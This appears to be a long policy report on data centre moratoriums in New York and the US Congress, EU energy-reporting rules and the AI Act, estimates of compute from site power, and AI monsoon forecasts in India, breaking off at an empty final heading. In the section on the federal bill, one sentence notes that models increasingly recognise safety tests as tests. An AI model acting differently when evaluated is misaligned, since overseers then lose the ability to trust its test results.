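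The 12 GW figure in most accounts of New York's pause is the total of requests to connect to the grid, not the capacity the order has stopped. Best Law Firms, citing the grid operator, gives about 12 GW for 48 proposals from large electricity users at the end of 2025, up from roughly 1 GW for six projects in 2022. Gonzalez's office counts 28 large data centres with 9.7 GW, while Inside Climate News reports 39 pending applications for hyperscale sites, the industry's term for the largest. The counts may differ because of their dates and whether they include other large users, such as factories.

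All of these totals are very large by local standards. The property company Cushman & Wakefield put operating data centre capacity in the New York and New Jersey market at 657 megawatts at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 megawatts in Virginia. If developers built everything in New York's queue, the state would have slightly more capacity than Virginia has now.

Choosing a threshold of 20 or 50 megawatts makes little difference to the total capacity. The 48 proposals average about 250 megawatts each. Even if ten of them fell between the two thresholds, they would add up to at most 500 megawatts. The lower threshold would matter more to towns that might get a medium-sized data centre than to the growth of compute.

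The capacity that the order delays must be much smaller than 12 GW. Many requests are speculative. Coleman's 80% abandonment rate for renewable energy projects is only a loose guide to data centres, but if it applied here, about 2.4 GW of New York's queue would be built. The pause won't apply to some of that because the application was complete, the site is exempt or the developer needs only local permits. A one-year pause in permits also may not delay projects that have to wait several years for a grid connection anyway.

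Memory production could support up to 25 GW of new AI servers worldwide each year through 2027. Delaying 2.4 GW would affect at most about a tenth of one year's possible growth, and only if all of those sites had been due to open in the same year. New York's pause alone is too small to slow frontier AI noticeably, especially since developers can build elsewhere.

The effect of the local votes is even harder to measure in megawatts. A ban counts as one win whether it stops a planned campus or applies to a town where nobody wanted to build. Mandan's proposed ban responds to a specific project that has not started construction, so it could block real capacity. In Hollis, officials lowered the moratorium's threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, which would cover buildings far too small to matter for training frontier models. The votes may have a larger effect on projects that never reach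 a ballot, if developers start avoiding places where they expect to lose.

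## The US bill tying data centre construction to AI safety law

A bill in the US Congress would halt data centre construction across the country until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced it on 25 March 2026. New York's pause, by contrast, will end once the state has studied how data centres affect its grid, water and air.

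The US Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, opens with sixteen findings, nearly all about AI rather than data centres. They include an estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity, and a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Only one finding mentions electricity, and none mentions climate change, which appears later among the conditions for lifting the moratorium.

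### What the bill would stop

A site of any size counts as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. As in New York, neighbouring buildings under the same control count together.

These tests would cover any site that could train a frontier model. A site drawing 20 megawatts could run about 16,000 of the Nvidia chips in Sastry and colleagues' example, not counting power for cooling, and two of its eight-chip servers would take a rack past 20 kilowatts. The tests would also cover many other sites. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, objects that ordinary cloud and business data centres can have the same features. AI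 made up only about a quarter of data centre workloads in 2025. A university cluster might also count, depending on what "at scale" means. New York's order, by contrast, exempts academic computing.

The halt is much stricter than New York's. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites the day the bill became law, even if they had all their permits.

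The bill also bans upgrades to existing data centres. Its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones might count as an upgrade, but the text is unclear. If such replacements are allowed, a company could keep gaining computing power without a new building by swapping in more efficient chips.

### What would end the halt

The halt would last until one or more new laws met every condition on a list and expressly ended it.

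| What the new laws must ensure | Who could deliver it in practice |
|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release | Congress and a federal agency |
| Workers share the gains from AI and robotics, and policies prevent job losses | Congress |
| New data centres do not raise utility bills | Developers, by paying their full grid costs |
| New data centres do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Developers, largely by using clean power |
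| Affected communities can approve or reject a site | Congress, though developers could win consent by offering local benefits |
| New data centres get no government subsidies | Developers, by doing without them |
| New data centres create union jobs with strong labour standards | Developers |

Federal reviewers would check that AI products are safe and effective, and that they do not threaten workers' wellbeing, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". This condition applies only to products before release, so a company could still train a model and use it internally without approval. The condition would therefore not address harm a model might cause inside the company that built it. The reviewers would also have to rely partly on tests that models increasingly recognise as tests.

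How strict the bill's climate condition is will depend on the accounting method, which the bill leaves to later laws. The condition looks strict, because any site that runs on gas power at night adds something to global warming. But market-based accounting would let a developer on a gas-heavy grid comply through contracts, while hourly matching would be harder to satisfy. A plant like xAI's in Southaven would fail under either method, because the emissions come from the company's own turbines.

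A company could therefore meet the climate condition by buying enough clean power, without changing its models. Any restraint on AI would then have to come from the conditions on safety, jobs and local consent.

The list cannot bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium after passing only a law on electricity bills, or without passing any law. Companies can currently keep building data centres while Congress is deadlocked over AI regulation. The bill would stop construction during such a deadlock, which would give companies a reason to accept a safety law, but also a reason to spend heavily on getting the moratorium repealed.

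### Reports and inspections

The Department of Energy would have to publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre. The reports would cover water and energy use, greenhouse gas emissions on and off the site, waste water, cooling chemicals, noise, jobs, wages and financing. They would give local regulators information they lack, especially on water.

An AI regulator would learn much less from the list, which does not include the number of chips, the models that developers train on them or the customers who rent them. The department could also issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites, both to check the reports and to enforce the moratorium. Inspections might reveal more, because a site can count as an AI data centre if it runs models at scale, so inspectors would have grounds to ask what its machines were doing.

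Enforcement could still be weak. The bill sets no fines, and its only sanction is that the department could make future permits depend on compliance. The department has spent much of 2026 ordering old coal plants to stay open. An energy secretary who opposed the moratorium might rarely use these powers.

### The ban on chip exports

If only the United States stopped building data centres, developers could go abroad. Purser points to Singapore, which paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of concerns about energy and land. Computing capacity in the region kept growing, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The Gulf states also want to host data centres. Capacity in the Middle East is forecast to grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years.

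Unlike Singapore, which had no control over the chips, the United States has a good deal. The bill would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips and other computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, whether the hardware is for AI data centres or for training or running models at scale elsewhere. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build "an AI that destroys the planet".

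"Comparable" refers to the whole list of conditions, including union labour and shared wealth. The United States has no such laws, and probably no other country does, so the ban would initially cut off allies such as Britain and Japan along with China. Purser argues that the United States is slowly losing its leverage over chips and should use what remains to get agreements on AI safety rather than to press its labour and environmental priorities on other countries. Long-lasting export controls also encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips.

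Purser is right that the conditions are too broad for an export rule. But the relocation argument is weaker against this bill than against a state's pause. The bill would halt construction in the US and ban most exports, so Nvidia would have few lawful buyers for new AI chips unless existing US data centres could still install them. That would come much closer to freezing the world's supply of compute than anything New York or a town council can do.

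Some chips would get past the ban, however, as they already do with the controls on chip exports to China. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan and need never enter the United States, so the ban's effectiveness would depend on how far US law applies to goods made abroad and on whether Taiwan cooperated.

### How much it would slow frontier AI

If the United States received half of the 25 GW of new AI servers possible each year, in line with its share of existing data centres, a national halt would delay roughly 12 GW a year. That is about five times the capacity that New York's pause might delay in total.

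Existing clusters would keep running, and frontier developers could rent more compute from others or move their own chips from serving customers to training. Andy Masley, who blogs about data centres and is worried about advanced AI, expects restrictions on construction to make AI slower and more expensive for the public while leaving the most dangerous training runs mostly unaffected.

Algorithms would also keep improving during a halt. At the recent pace, a cluster of fixed size could in two years do work that would take eight times as many chips today. Progress would probably be slower, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The largest future training runs would need sites that do not exist yet. A national halt might therefore have little effect on frontier models at first but a large effect after a year or two, when developers had run out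 of chips to reassign.

Masley is much more dismissive of smaller measures, and cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The delay would be shorter if any of the blocked sites moved elsewhere. But Masley thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy, and the Sanders bill includes both.

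Delaying construction is useful only if someone uses the time to work on AI safety. The bill requires a federal review of AI products but does not create an agency to carry it out, hire evaluators or fund safety research. Purser would rather have Congress protect employees who report dangers and fund an AI safety institute that could require tests of frontier models. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) makes a related criticism from the left, calling a block on construction "a tempting shortcut".

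*Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, is mainly about state and local pauses on data centres. It argues that these pauses may quiet a community's resistance for a while but will not slow the national momentum behind data centres. Brookings argues that a pause only works if officials use it to gather data, make companies disclose more, and bring legislators, industry and residents together. It also wants enforceable protection for electricity customers instead of companies' voluntary promises.

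The federal bill partly answers this objection, since quarterly reports on every site would supply much of the data that Brookings finds missing. The objection still holds for AI itself. If Congress passed the bill and then spent two years arguing about the safety law, the country would have fewer data centres than it otherwise would, but it would be no better able to judge whether a model was safe.

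### Prospects after the November elections

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) names nine cosponsors, all Democrats. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

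They would do so with more powerful allies. Democrats won both chambers in November, and two weeks later a group of current and incoming House members held a press conference to demand a national moratorium. According to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), the group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely controls what reaches the House floor. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, has also called for a national moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also urged colleagues to act on a moratorium before their party loses its majority.

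Most of the new Congress would rather regulate data centres than stop them. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) examined the positions of 393 winning candidates. Only 16% supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government (23% of Democrats and 3% of Republicans), while 62% supported regulation or conditions on development. President Trump could also veto the bill, which Congress could override only with two-thirds of both chambers. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) quotes an analyst who expects a similar proposal in the new Congress but doubts how far it will get. For now, the bill is more likely to give its supporters leverage in negotiations over milder measures than to become law.

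### Supporters and opponents

The bill's two sponsors stress different things. Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez has spoken of the "existential harm" that AI poses to society, but her office's summary in June replaced "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability". The US House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still refers to "the future of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment on Sanders's idea of halting AI technology itself, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). The Office of Representative Terri Sewell's *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026) makes no such claims about AI and stresses the demand for water and other public resources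 in Alabama.

Much of the organised support comes from environmental and consumer groups. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns on both subjects, hosted the November press conference. Its *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) shows how broad the network had become by June. One partner cited environmental, economic and public health harms as reasons for a pause. Transcend's *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* describes a broader and more bipartisan movement than the one behind the Green New Deal, an earlier plan for climate and jobs.

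The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* supports the bill's approach but says federal rules should leave states and towns free to make their own. The Sanders bill has no clause to guarantee this. The omission could matter in negotiations, because the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

The administration's main objection is competition with China. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag", and that John Fetterman, a Democratic senator, agreed. The export ban weakens this argument, since it would also deny China American chips. But China could keep building with its own chips and smuggled ones while US construction was stopped, and the bill has no way to suspend the moratorium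 if that happened.

The White House's answer to complaints about electricity is a promise by companies including Google, OpenAI and xAI to build or buy new power supplies for their data centres and pay for grid upgrades. Sanders replied that voters need more than voluntary assurances. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, opposed the bill before its sponsors had announced it, and warned that it would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

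People who work on AI safety disagree about whether to join this alliance. One reader replying to Purser's essay argued that the bill introduces people who care about pollution or jobs to the risks of advanced AI, and that they may listen because it also addresses their concerns. Purser fears that a moratorium led by progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause just when it needs support from both parties. Hawley's position suggests that this has not happened yet.

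Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports a wider doubt from the writer Anton Leicht, who expects a mass movement to end up promoting misguided proposals. Masley worries that voters will see a ban on data centres as the toughest possible stance on AI, which would let a politician take credit for a ban without ever regulating the models. Masley also objects to winning allies with bad statistics, especially about water. Safety advocates already have to persuade the public of some surprising claims about AI, and this will be harder if people catch them exaggerating about something easy to check.

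### Whether the alliance would last

The alliance depends on keeping the conditions together, but Congress is already considering electricity bills separately. Edwards describes a proposal, the GRID Savings Act, that would make data centres of 150 megawatts or more pay the grid costs they cause. Senate Democrats blocked a weaker Republican bill, which their leader, Chuck Schumer, called "toothless", but they might well accept a strong bill on electricity costs that did nothing about AI safety.

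Many voters would probably be satisfied with that. Masley cites a Heatmap poll that let people explain in their own words why they opposed data centres, and very few gave reasons related to AI safety. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted by Newsweek, also distinguishes a coalition that demands accountability from one that is prepared to halt construction nationally.

Environmental groups might disagree with people worried about electricity bills even before AI safety came up. Hawley has cosponsored the GRID Act with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require new data centres of 20 megawatts or more to stay off the grid and use their own power. This would protect other customers from the cost of grid upgrades. But developers in a hurry tend to choose gas, which could lead to more plants like the one in Southaven.

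Even if developers paid their full costs and used clean power, some opponents would still object to AI itself. Brookings notes that people also worry about AI taking jobs and about technology companies gaining too much power. These worries could hold part of the alliance together for longer than concerns about climate or electricity would, but they do not necessarily lead people to support safety tests. Someone who fears losing a job may prefer better unemployment insurance or a tax on AI companies to a federal review of dangerous capabilities.

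The order in which Congress acts therefore matters to AI safety advocates. While the conditions remain in one bill, people who want lower electricity costs also have a reason to support a safety review. If Congress deals with electricity costs first, many of those people may no longer be involved when the debate on safety begins.

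## European rules on reporting energy use

Since 2024, European Union law has required data centre operators to report how much power their computers can draw and how much energy they use. The US moratorium bill would have the Energy Department publish similar figures every quarter. The EU introduced its reporting rules to improve energy efficiency, but a government might also use the reports to identify where developers could train a frontier model, because a site's power supply limits how much compute it can run. Another EU law, the AI Act, requires developers to document the energy use of individual models.

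### What data centres report

The reporting duty comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive, which the EU revised in 2023. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. It covers data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts (kW), not counting cooling. By 15 May each year, operators must send figures for the previous calendar year to a European database, either directly or through a national scheme.

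Each return lists the site's owner, operator and municipality, the power rating and energy use of its computing equipment, the site's total energy and water use, and the amount of renewable power. Operators also report their servers' combined performance on a standard test, their storage capacity and the data traffic in and out, which come closer to measuring compute. But the form has no entry for AI accelerators or for the kind of work the machines do, so the operator of a site that trains a frontier model could file much the same return as the operator of one that processes bank payments.

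The form also does not identify a site's customers. Many companies keep their own servers in space rented from a data centre operator. The operator may collect these customers' figures through an anonymous internal system, so even the operator may not know which figures belong to which customer.

The Commission, the EU's executive body, can see every report, and national governments can see those from their own territory. The public can see only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The largest published size category is "more than 10 megawatts", so a 12-megawatt site and a gigawatt campus are in the same category.

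The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, is part of the Commission, so it might be able to use individual returns without a new law. However, the Commission designed the database to rate sustainability, and the regulation has no provision for using it to supervise AI.

### Missing returns

Most operators have not reported. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) cites EU figures showing that about 770 data centres had filed returns, or 36% of those that should have. This implies that nearly 1,400 had filed nothing. The Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. If the unreliable data are spread evenly, usable returns cover less than 30% of the sites required to report.

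The share of total capacity could be higher, because large companies are more likely to have staff who handle such reports. EU data centres had 12 GW of capacity in 2025 and should have 28 GW by 2030, according to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026).

A partial sample may be enough to estimate average efficiency if the missing sites resemble the others. It is much less useful for overseeing compute, since one unreported 100-megawatt site could matter more than hundreds of small ones. SOMO's *EU's data centre expansion will fast track profits and power* (2026) reproduces a reply, apparently from the Commission, to criticism that the Commission had not monitored data centre capacity. The reply cited the energy reporting rules, but these are a weak answer while nearly two-thirds of sites are missing from the data.

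### Efficiency labels

The main change in 2026 is a public label for individual data centres, like those on fridges. The European Commission published the rules on 21 September in its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to examine them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

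Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the July draft, says the first labels are due by 15 August 2027. They would grade each site from A to G on power usage effectiveness (the ratio of total energy to computing energy) and on litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of computing. For energy, a ratio of 1.15 or less would earn an A and a ratio above 1.90 would earn a G.

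The public would learn little about compute from the labels, because the grades are based on ratios, which do not depend on a site's size. A 1-megawatt site and a 1-gigawatt site with equally efficient cooling would get the same grade. The water grade has a similar weakness for people in dry places, who need to know how many litres a site takes in total.

Power usage effectiveness can get worse when a site saves energy. Suppose a data centre's computers draw 10 megawatts and its cooling and other equipment draw 2, so the ratio of total power to computing power is 1.2. If more efficient computers draw only 8 megawatts and the other equipment still draws 2, total demand falls from 12 to 10 megawatts, but the ratio rises to 1.25. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026) argue in *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* that such scores can also reward operators for building larger sites with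 newer cooling, while total use of energy and water grows.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association criticised the data centre rating scheme on the day the Commission adopted it, in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). Its objection that the scheme overlooks geography has some merit, since cooling a data centre is harder in southern Spain than in northern Sweden.

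Later changes could help AI regulators more. The Commission has to review the scheme by the end of 2028 and may then add measures of computing equipment's performance and audits of some reports. Data centres currently have to report their performance but don't have to meet a minimum standard. The Commission plans to propose minimum standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). A public consultation on them runs until 14 December 2026.

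### Energy documentation under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to any model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained. Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, must document the compute used for training and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. This requirement is in the Act's Annex XI, according to *VERA* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking AI systems against the Act. The AI Office can ask for the documents, but providers do not have to publish them.

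The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Energy use does not trigger any of these duties. The main change for general-purpose models in 2026 was stronger enforcement, as the Act's timetable allowed the Commission to fine providers from August.

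*The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) points out that the energy documentation required by European rules concentrates on development and largely neglects the energy models consume in use, which is often a large part of the total. A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) may also be unable to observe how much energy the model's training took. *VERA*'s tool addresses part of the problem by measuring the energy each test run uses on the user's own hardware.

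### From megawatts to FLOP

A site's power gives a rough upper limit on how quickly it could train a model past the Act's threshold:

number of accelerators = site power ÷ overhead ratio ÷ power per accelerator

training time = 10^25 FLOP ÷ (number of accelerators × useful operations per second)

At a 100-megawatt site where cooling and other overhead add 20% to the computers' demand, about 83 megawatts reaches the computers. If each accelerator needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and network, the site can run about 60,000 of them. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, they would together perform 10^25 FLOP in about five days.

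| Site | Accelerators (2022 type) | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Estimated time with 2026 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 60,000 | 5 days | 1.5 days |
| 50 megawatts | 30,000 | 10 days | 3 days |
| 20 megawatts | 12,000 | 24 days | 7 days |
| 500 kW of computing equipment | 360 | 2.2 years | 8 months |

The last row has no deduction for overhead because the EU's threshold counts only computing equipment. For the other rows, 20% is realistic because Onitiu and colleagues cite an average ratio of 1.21 for EU data centres above 10 megawatts.

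The first two columns of results describe chips like Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, running at about 40% of their peak speed. The last column assumes that chips' work per watt has since grown by 35% a year, the middle of Spencer and Singh's range, which makes them 3.3 times as efficient after four years. This is an estimate from a trend, and a particular chip could do better or worse.

Other reasonable assumptions give similar answers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, uses a figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would hold 100,000 of the chips and could reach the threshold in three days instead of five.

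The EU's 500 kW reporting threshold is low enough to be useful for the AI Act. A site just below it would need most of a year to train a model past 10^25 FLOP by itself, even with current chips. But developers can split a training run between sites.

The 500 kW reporting threshold may be too high for some proposed treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above fixed limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. With current chips, a 500 kW site could pass the lowest limit in 24 days, and a 100 MW site would take about five months to pass the highest.

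### What energy data can show

If operators reported fully, the Commission could see where the large sites are, how much computing they could support and how fast they are growing. A site that went from 20 to 100 megawatts in a year would clearly merit a closer look. But a site's power gives only an upper limit on its AI computing, because it may hold ordinary servers.

Annual energy totals cannot reveal a single training run, because a five-day run takes up 1.3% of a site's year, which is less than the normal variation in the site's workload. A run that finished in January would also first appear in a report due 16 months later.

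The documents required by the AI Act could fill part of this gap, since they describe individual models. With the older chips above, training to 10^25 FLOP would use about 12 gigawatt-hours. If a developer reported that much energy but only half that compute, the AI Office would have reason to investigate. The developer might have used inefficient chips, or it might have understated the compute to keep the model below the threshold. This check is useless if the developer calculated the energy figure from the compute figure, as the word "estimated" allows. Many frontier models are also trained outside the EU, where the AI Office has no data centre returns to compare with the developer's documents.

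Energy data reveal even less about danger. The same electricity could train a weather model or one that helps people make weapons.

Researchers who study how countries could verify an AI agreement want more detailed measurements. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), patterns in a site's power draw may help distinguish AI development from everyday use, as part of a system that also includes inspections and cameras. Chips in a training run often work in step, so their power demand can rise and fall together, while demand from a chatbot tends to follow its users' daily routines. The two are becoming harder to tell apart because developers now also have models write large amounts of text during training. Telling them apart also requires frequent readings from inside the site, which the EU does not collect.

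Power records can also help find undeclared sites. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include monitoring power consumption. A power company can see a steady 10-megawatt load, but the load does not prove that a site runs AI, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills can look similar. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Sites below about 10 megawatts are much harder to detect from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this threshold comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

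The EU scheme covers sites far smaller than 10 megawatts because it relies on operators to declare them, but an operator with something to hide can choose not to report. Governments could compare the reports with power companies' customer records to help identify operators who have not filed, including any running a secret AI site.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that tracking the chips would be better. Based on a 2024 estimate, it reports that more than 80% of data centre power does not go to AI, so rules for all large data centres would cover many irrelevant sites. AI's share has grown since, but the objection still applies to a 500 kW threshold. Adding the number and type of AI accelerators to the EU's form would remove much of the guesswork about sites that report.

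### Trade secrets, security and burden

The Commission's first draft of the reporting rules, in December 2023, called for publishing the data in aggregated form. Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then both proposed the same clause to make all information about individual sites confidential. Schmidt and Joyner found that the final text included it almost word for word. The Commission told them that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* quotes an email in which a Commission official said the Commission had so far refused every request for the data from the media and the public.

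Companies have reason to keep a site's energy use secret, because it gives competitors a rough idea of the site's compute and growth. But Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of many of the largest sites from permits and satellite images. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the blanket secrecy clause could violate EU transparency rules, in particular the EU's duties under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion, favours deciding case by case what deserves protection. The Commission could then publish energy and water use while withholding server performance and data traffic. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to scrap the clause.

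Another reason for secrecy, sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner, is that operators might stop reporting if the Commission published figures for each site. This is a poor argument because reporting is a legal duty, and most operators have not reported even with their data kept secret. Secrecy prevents journalists and researchers from noticing errors or missing sites, though the AI Office can still use the reports.

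Security is a better reason for secrecy. The energy reports describe a site's backup power and cooling, which could help a saboteur. Governments also have their own sites to protect, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that they may refuse inspections of data centres that run classified networks. Linklaters notes that the labelling rules exempt data centres that support defence and civil protection, so energy reporting may miss military AI altogether.

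To reduce the reporting burden, DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked the Commission to let operators report once, using one consistent set of data, and to be lenient about some of the indicators. Operators already need meters to pay their electricity bills, but measuring computing and cooling separately can require more meters, and operators who rent out space need information from their customers. The Commission says the new labels add no burden because they reuse data that operators already report, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. Reporting the number of accelerators would be easy for a company that owns its chips but harder for one that rents out space.

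### Voluntary rules elsewhere

Binding rules like these are unusual. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) counted 36 government frameworks on AI's environmental effects and classed only six as legally binding, including a bill in Panama that had not yet passed.

In their review *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) conclude that environmental governance of AI still relies mainly on voluntary measures, most of which lack clear means of enforcement. They also describe how negotiators weakened the environmental provisions that the European Parliament wanted in the AI Act. Beyond the documentation duty, the Act leaves environmental matters largely to technical standards and voluntary codes of conduct.

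According to Schön and colleagues, regulation is difficult partly because officials may be able to measure AI's total environmental effects but struggle to attribute them to a particular model or company. Europe's two sets of rules could help if officials combined them, since one covers sites and the other covers models. At present, data centre reports do not list the models each site runs, and the AI Act requires developers to report a model's energy use but not to break it down by site.

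## AI monsoon forecasts in India and AI climate models

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers the probability that monsoon rains would start near them in each of the next four weeks. The forecasts came partly from AI weather models, which learn from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics.

Farming employs about half of India's population, and most of the country gets 70% to 90% of its rain between June and September, according to IPS's *India's Farmers Could Use Better Monsoon Forecasts* (2024). Farmers who sow after the first showers can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, but waiting too long uses up part of the growing season. Public forecasts used to be little help in deciding when to sow. The India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, predicted when the monsoon would reach Kerala, at the country's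 southern tip. But that date has little correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere, according to *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026).

### Testing the models on past monsoons

A team led from the University of Chicago chose the models. It first defined monsoon onset in a way that would be useful to farmers, as the first five-day wet spell with a normal amount of rain for the place, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days.

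Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, compared six AI models with a leading physics-based model from the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They ran the AI models on past years as if forecasting live, starting a new forecast twice a week from May, which allowed for both false alarms and missed monsoon onsets. Most of the AI models were trained on weather data from 1979 to about 2018, so the fairest tests used 2019 to 2024 and 1965 to 1978, for which India has good rain-gauge records.

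In central India, most models predicted monsoon onset up to 15 days ahead with an average error about two days smaller than that of a forecast using the historical average date. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most did about as well as the historical average or worse, though a few, including the physics-based model, had some skill up to three weeks ahead.

The team chose NeuralGCM, from Google, and AIFS, from ECMWF. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* claims that these two consistently beat the other AI and conventional models. Masiwal and colleagues are more cautious, finding that no model was best on every measure and that there were too few seasons to rank them. Practical problems ruled out several other models. GenCast was accurate but took about 100 times as much computing, and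 FuXi failed to predict any onset in some summers.

The historical average date is also too easy to beat. By late June, a farmer who has seen no lasting rain knows that it must come soon. Aitken and colleagues built this knowledge into a tougher baseline:

chance of onset next week = (share of past onsets in that week) ÷ (share of past onsets in that week or later)

In one region, 9% of monsoon onsets fall in the week after 26 June. Only about a fifth of onsets come after that date, so if the rains have not started by then, the chance that they will start in the coming week is 42%.

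Compared with this baseline, forecasts from the AI models alone were not good enough to send out more than a week ahead. The team therefore blended them with the baseline, which draws on 124 years of Indian rainfall records. The blend gives a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when a true onset is likely, and it relies on each source most at the forecast range where that source performs best.

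The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the blend's score was about 15% better than the tougher baseline one week ahead, and a smaller advantage remained out to four weeks. On the older seasons, the advantage lasted only three weeks. These gains are useful, but the four-week forecast relies heavily on the old rainfall records.

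### The 2025 season

In the system's first live season, the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May 2025, eight days early, then stalled from 29 May for more than two weeks. A farmer who followed the news from Kerala might have sown far too soon. NeuralGCM and AIFS both predicted the pause two to three weeks ahead, and the blend's Brier score was about 20% better than that of the historical average, partly because the average did unusually badly that year. The 2025 season is still the best evidence for the system, because the team archived its forecasts publicly before anyone knew the outcome.

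Delivery was less successful. The forecasts covered 28 squares, each roughly 200 kilometres across, and in seven of them the rains had started, by the team's own definition, before any message went out. Aitken and colleagues left these cases out of the accuracy figures because they do not measure the model's performance, but farmers in those squares got the forecasts too late to use them.

The team also avoided areas where dry spells often follow the first rains, or where onset dates vary a lot within a square. This was sensible for a first attempt, because a bad forecast can lead a farmer to lose the crop. But it excluded some of the farmers who would benefit most from a reliable forecast.

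### How farmers responded

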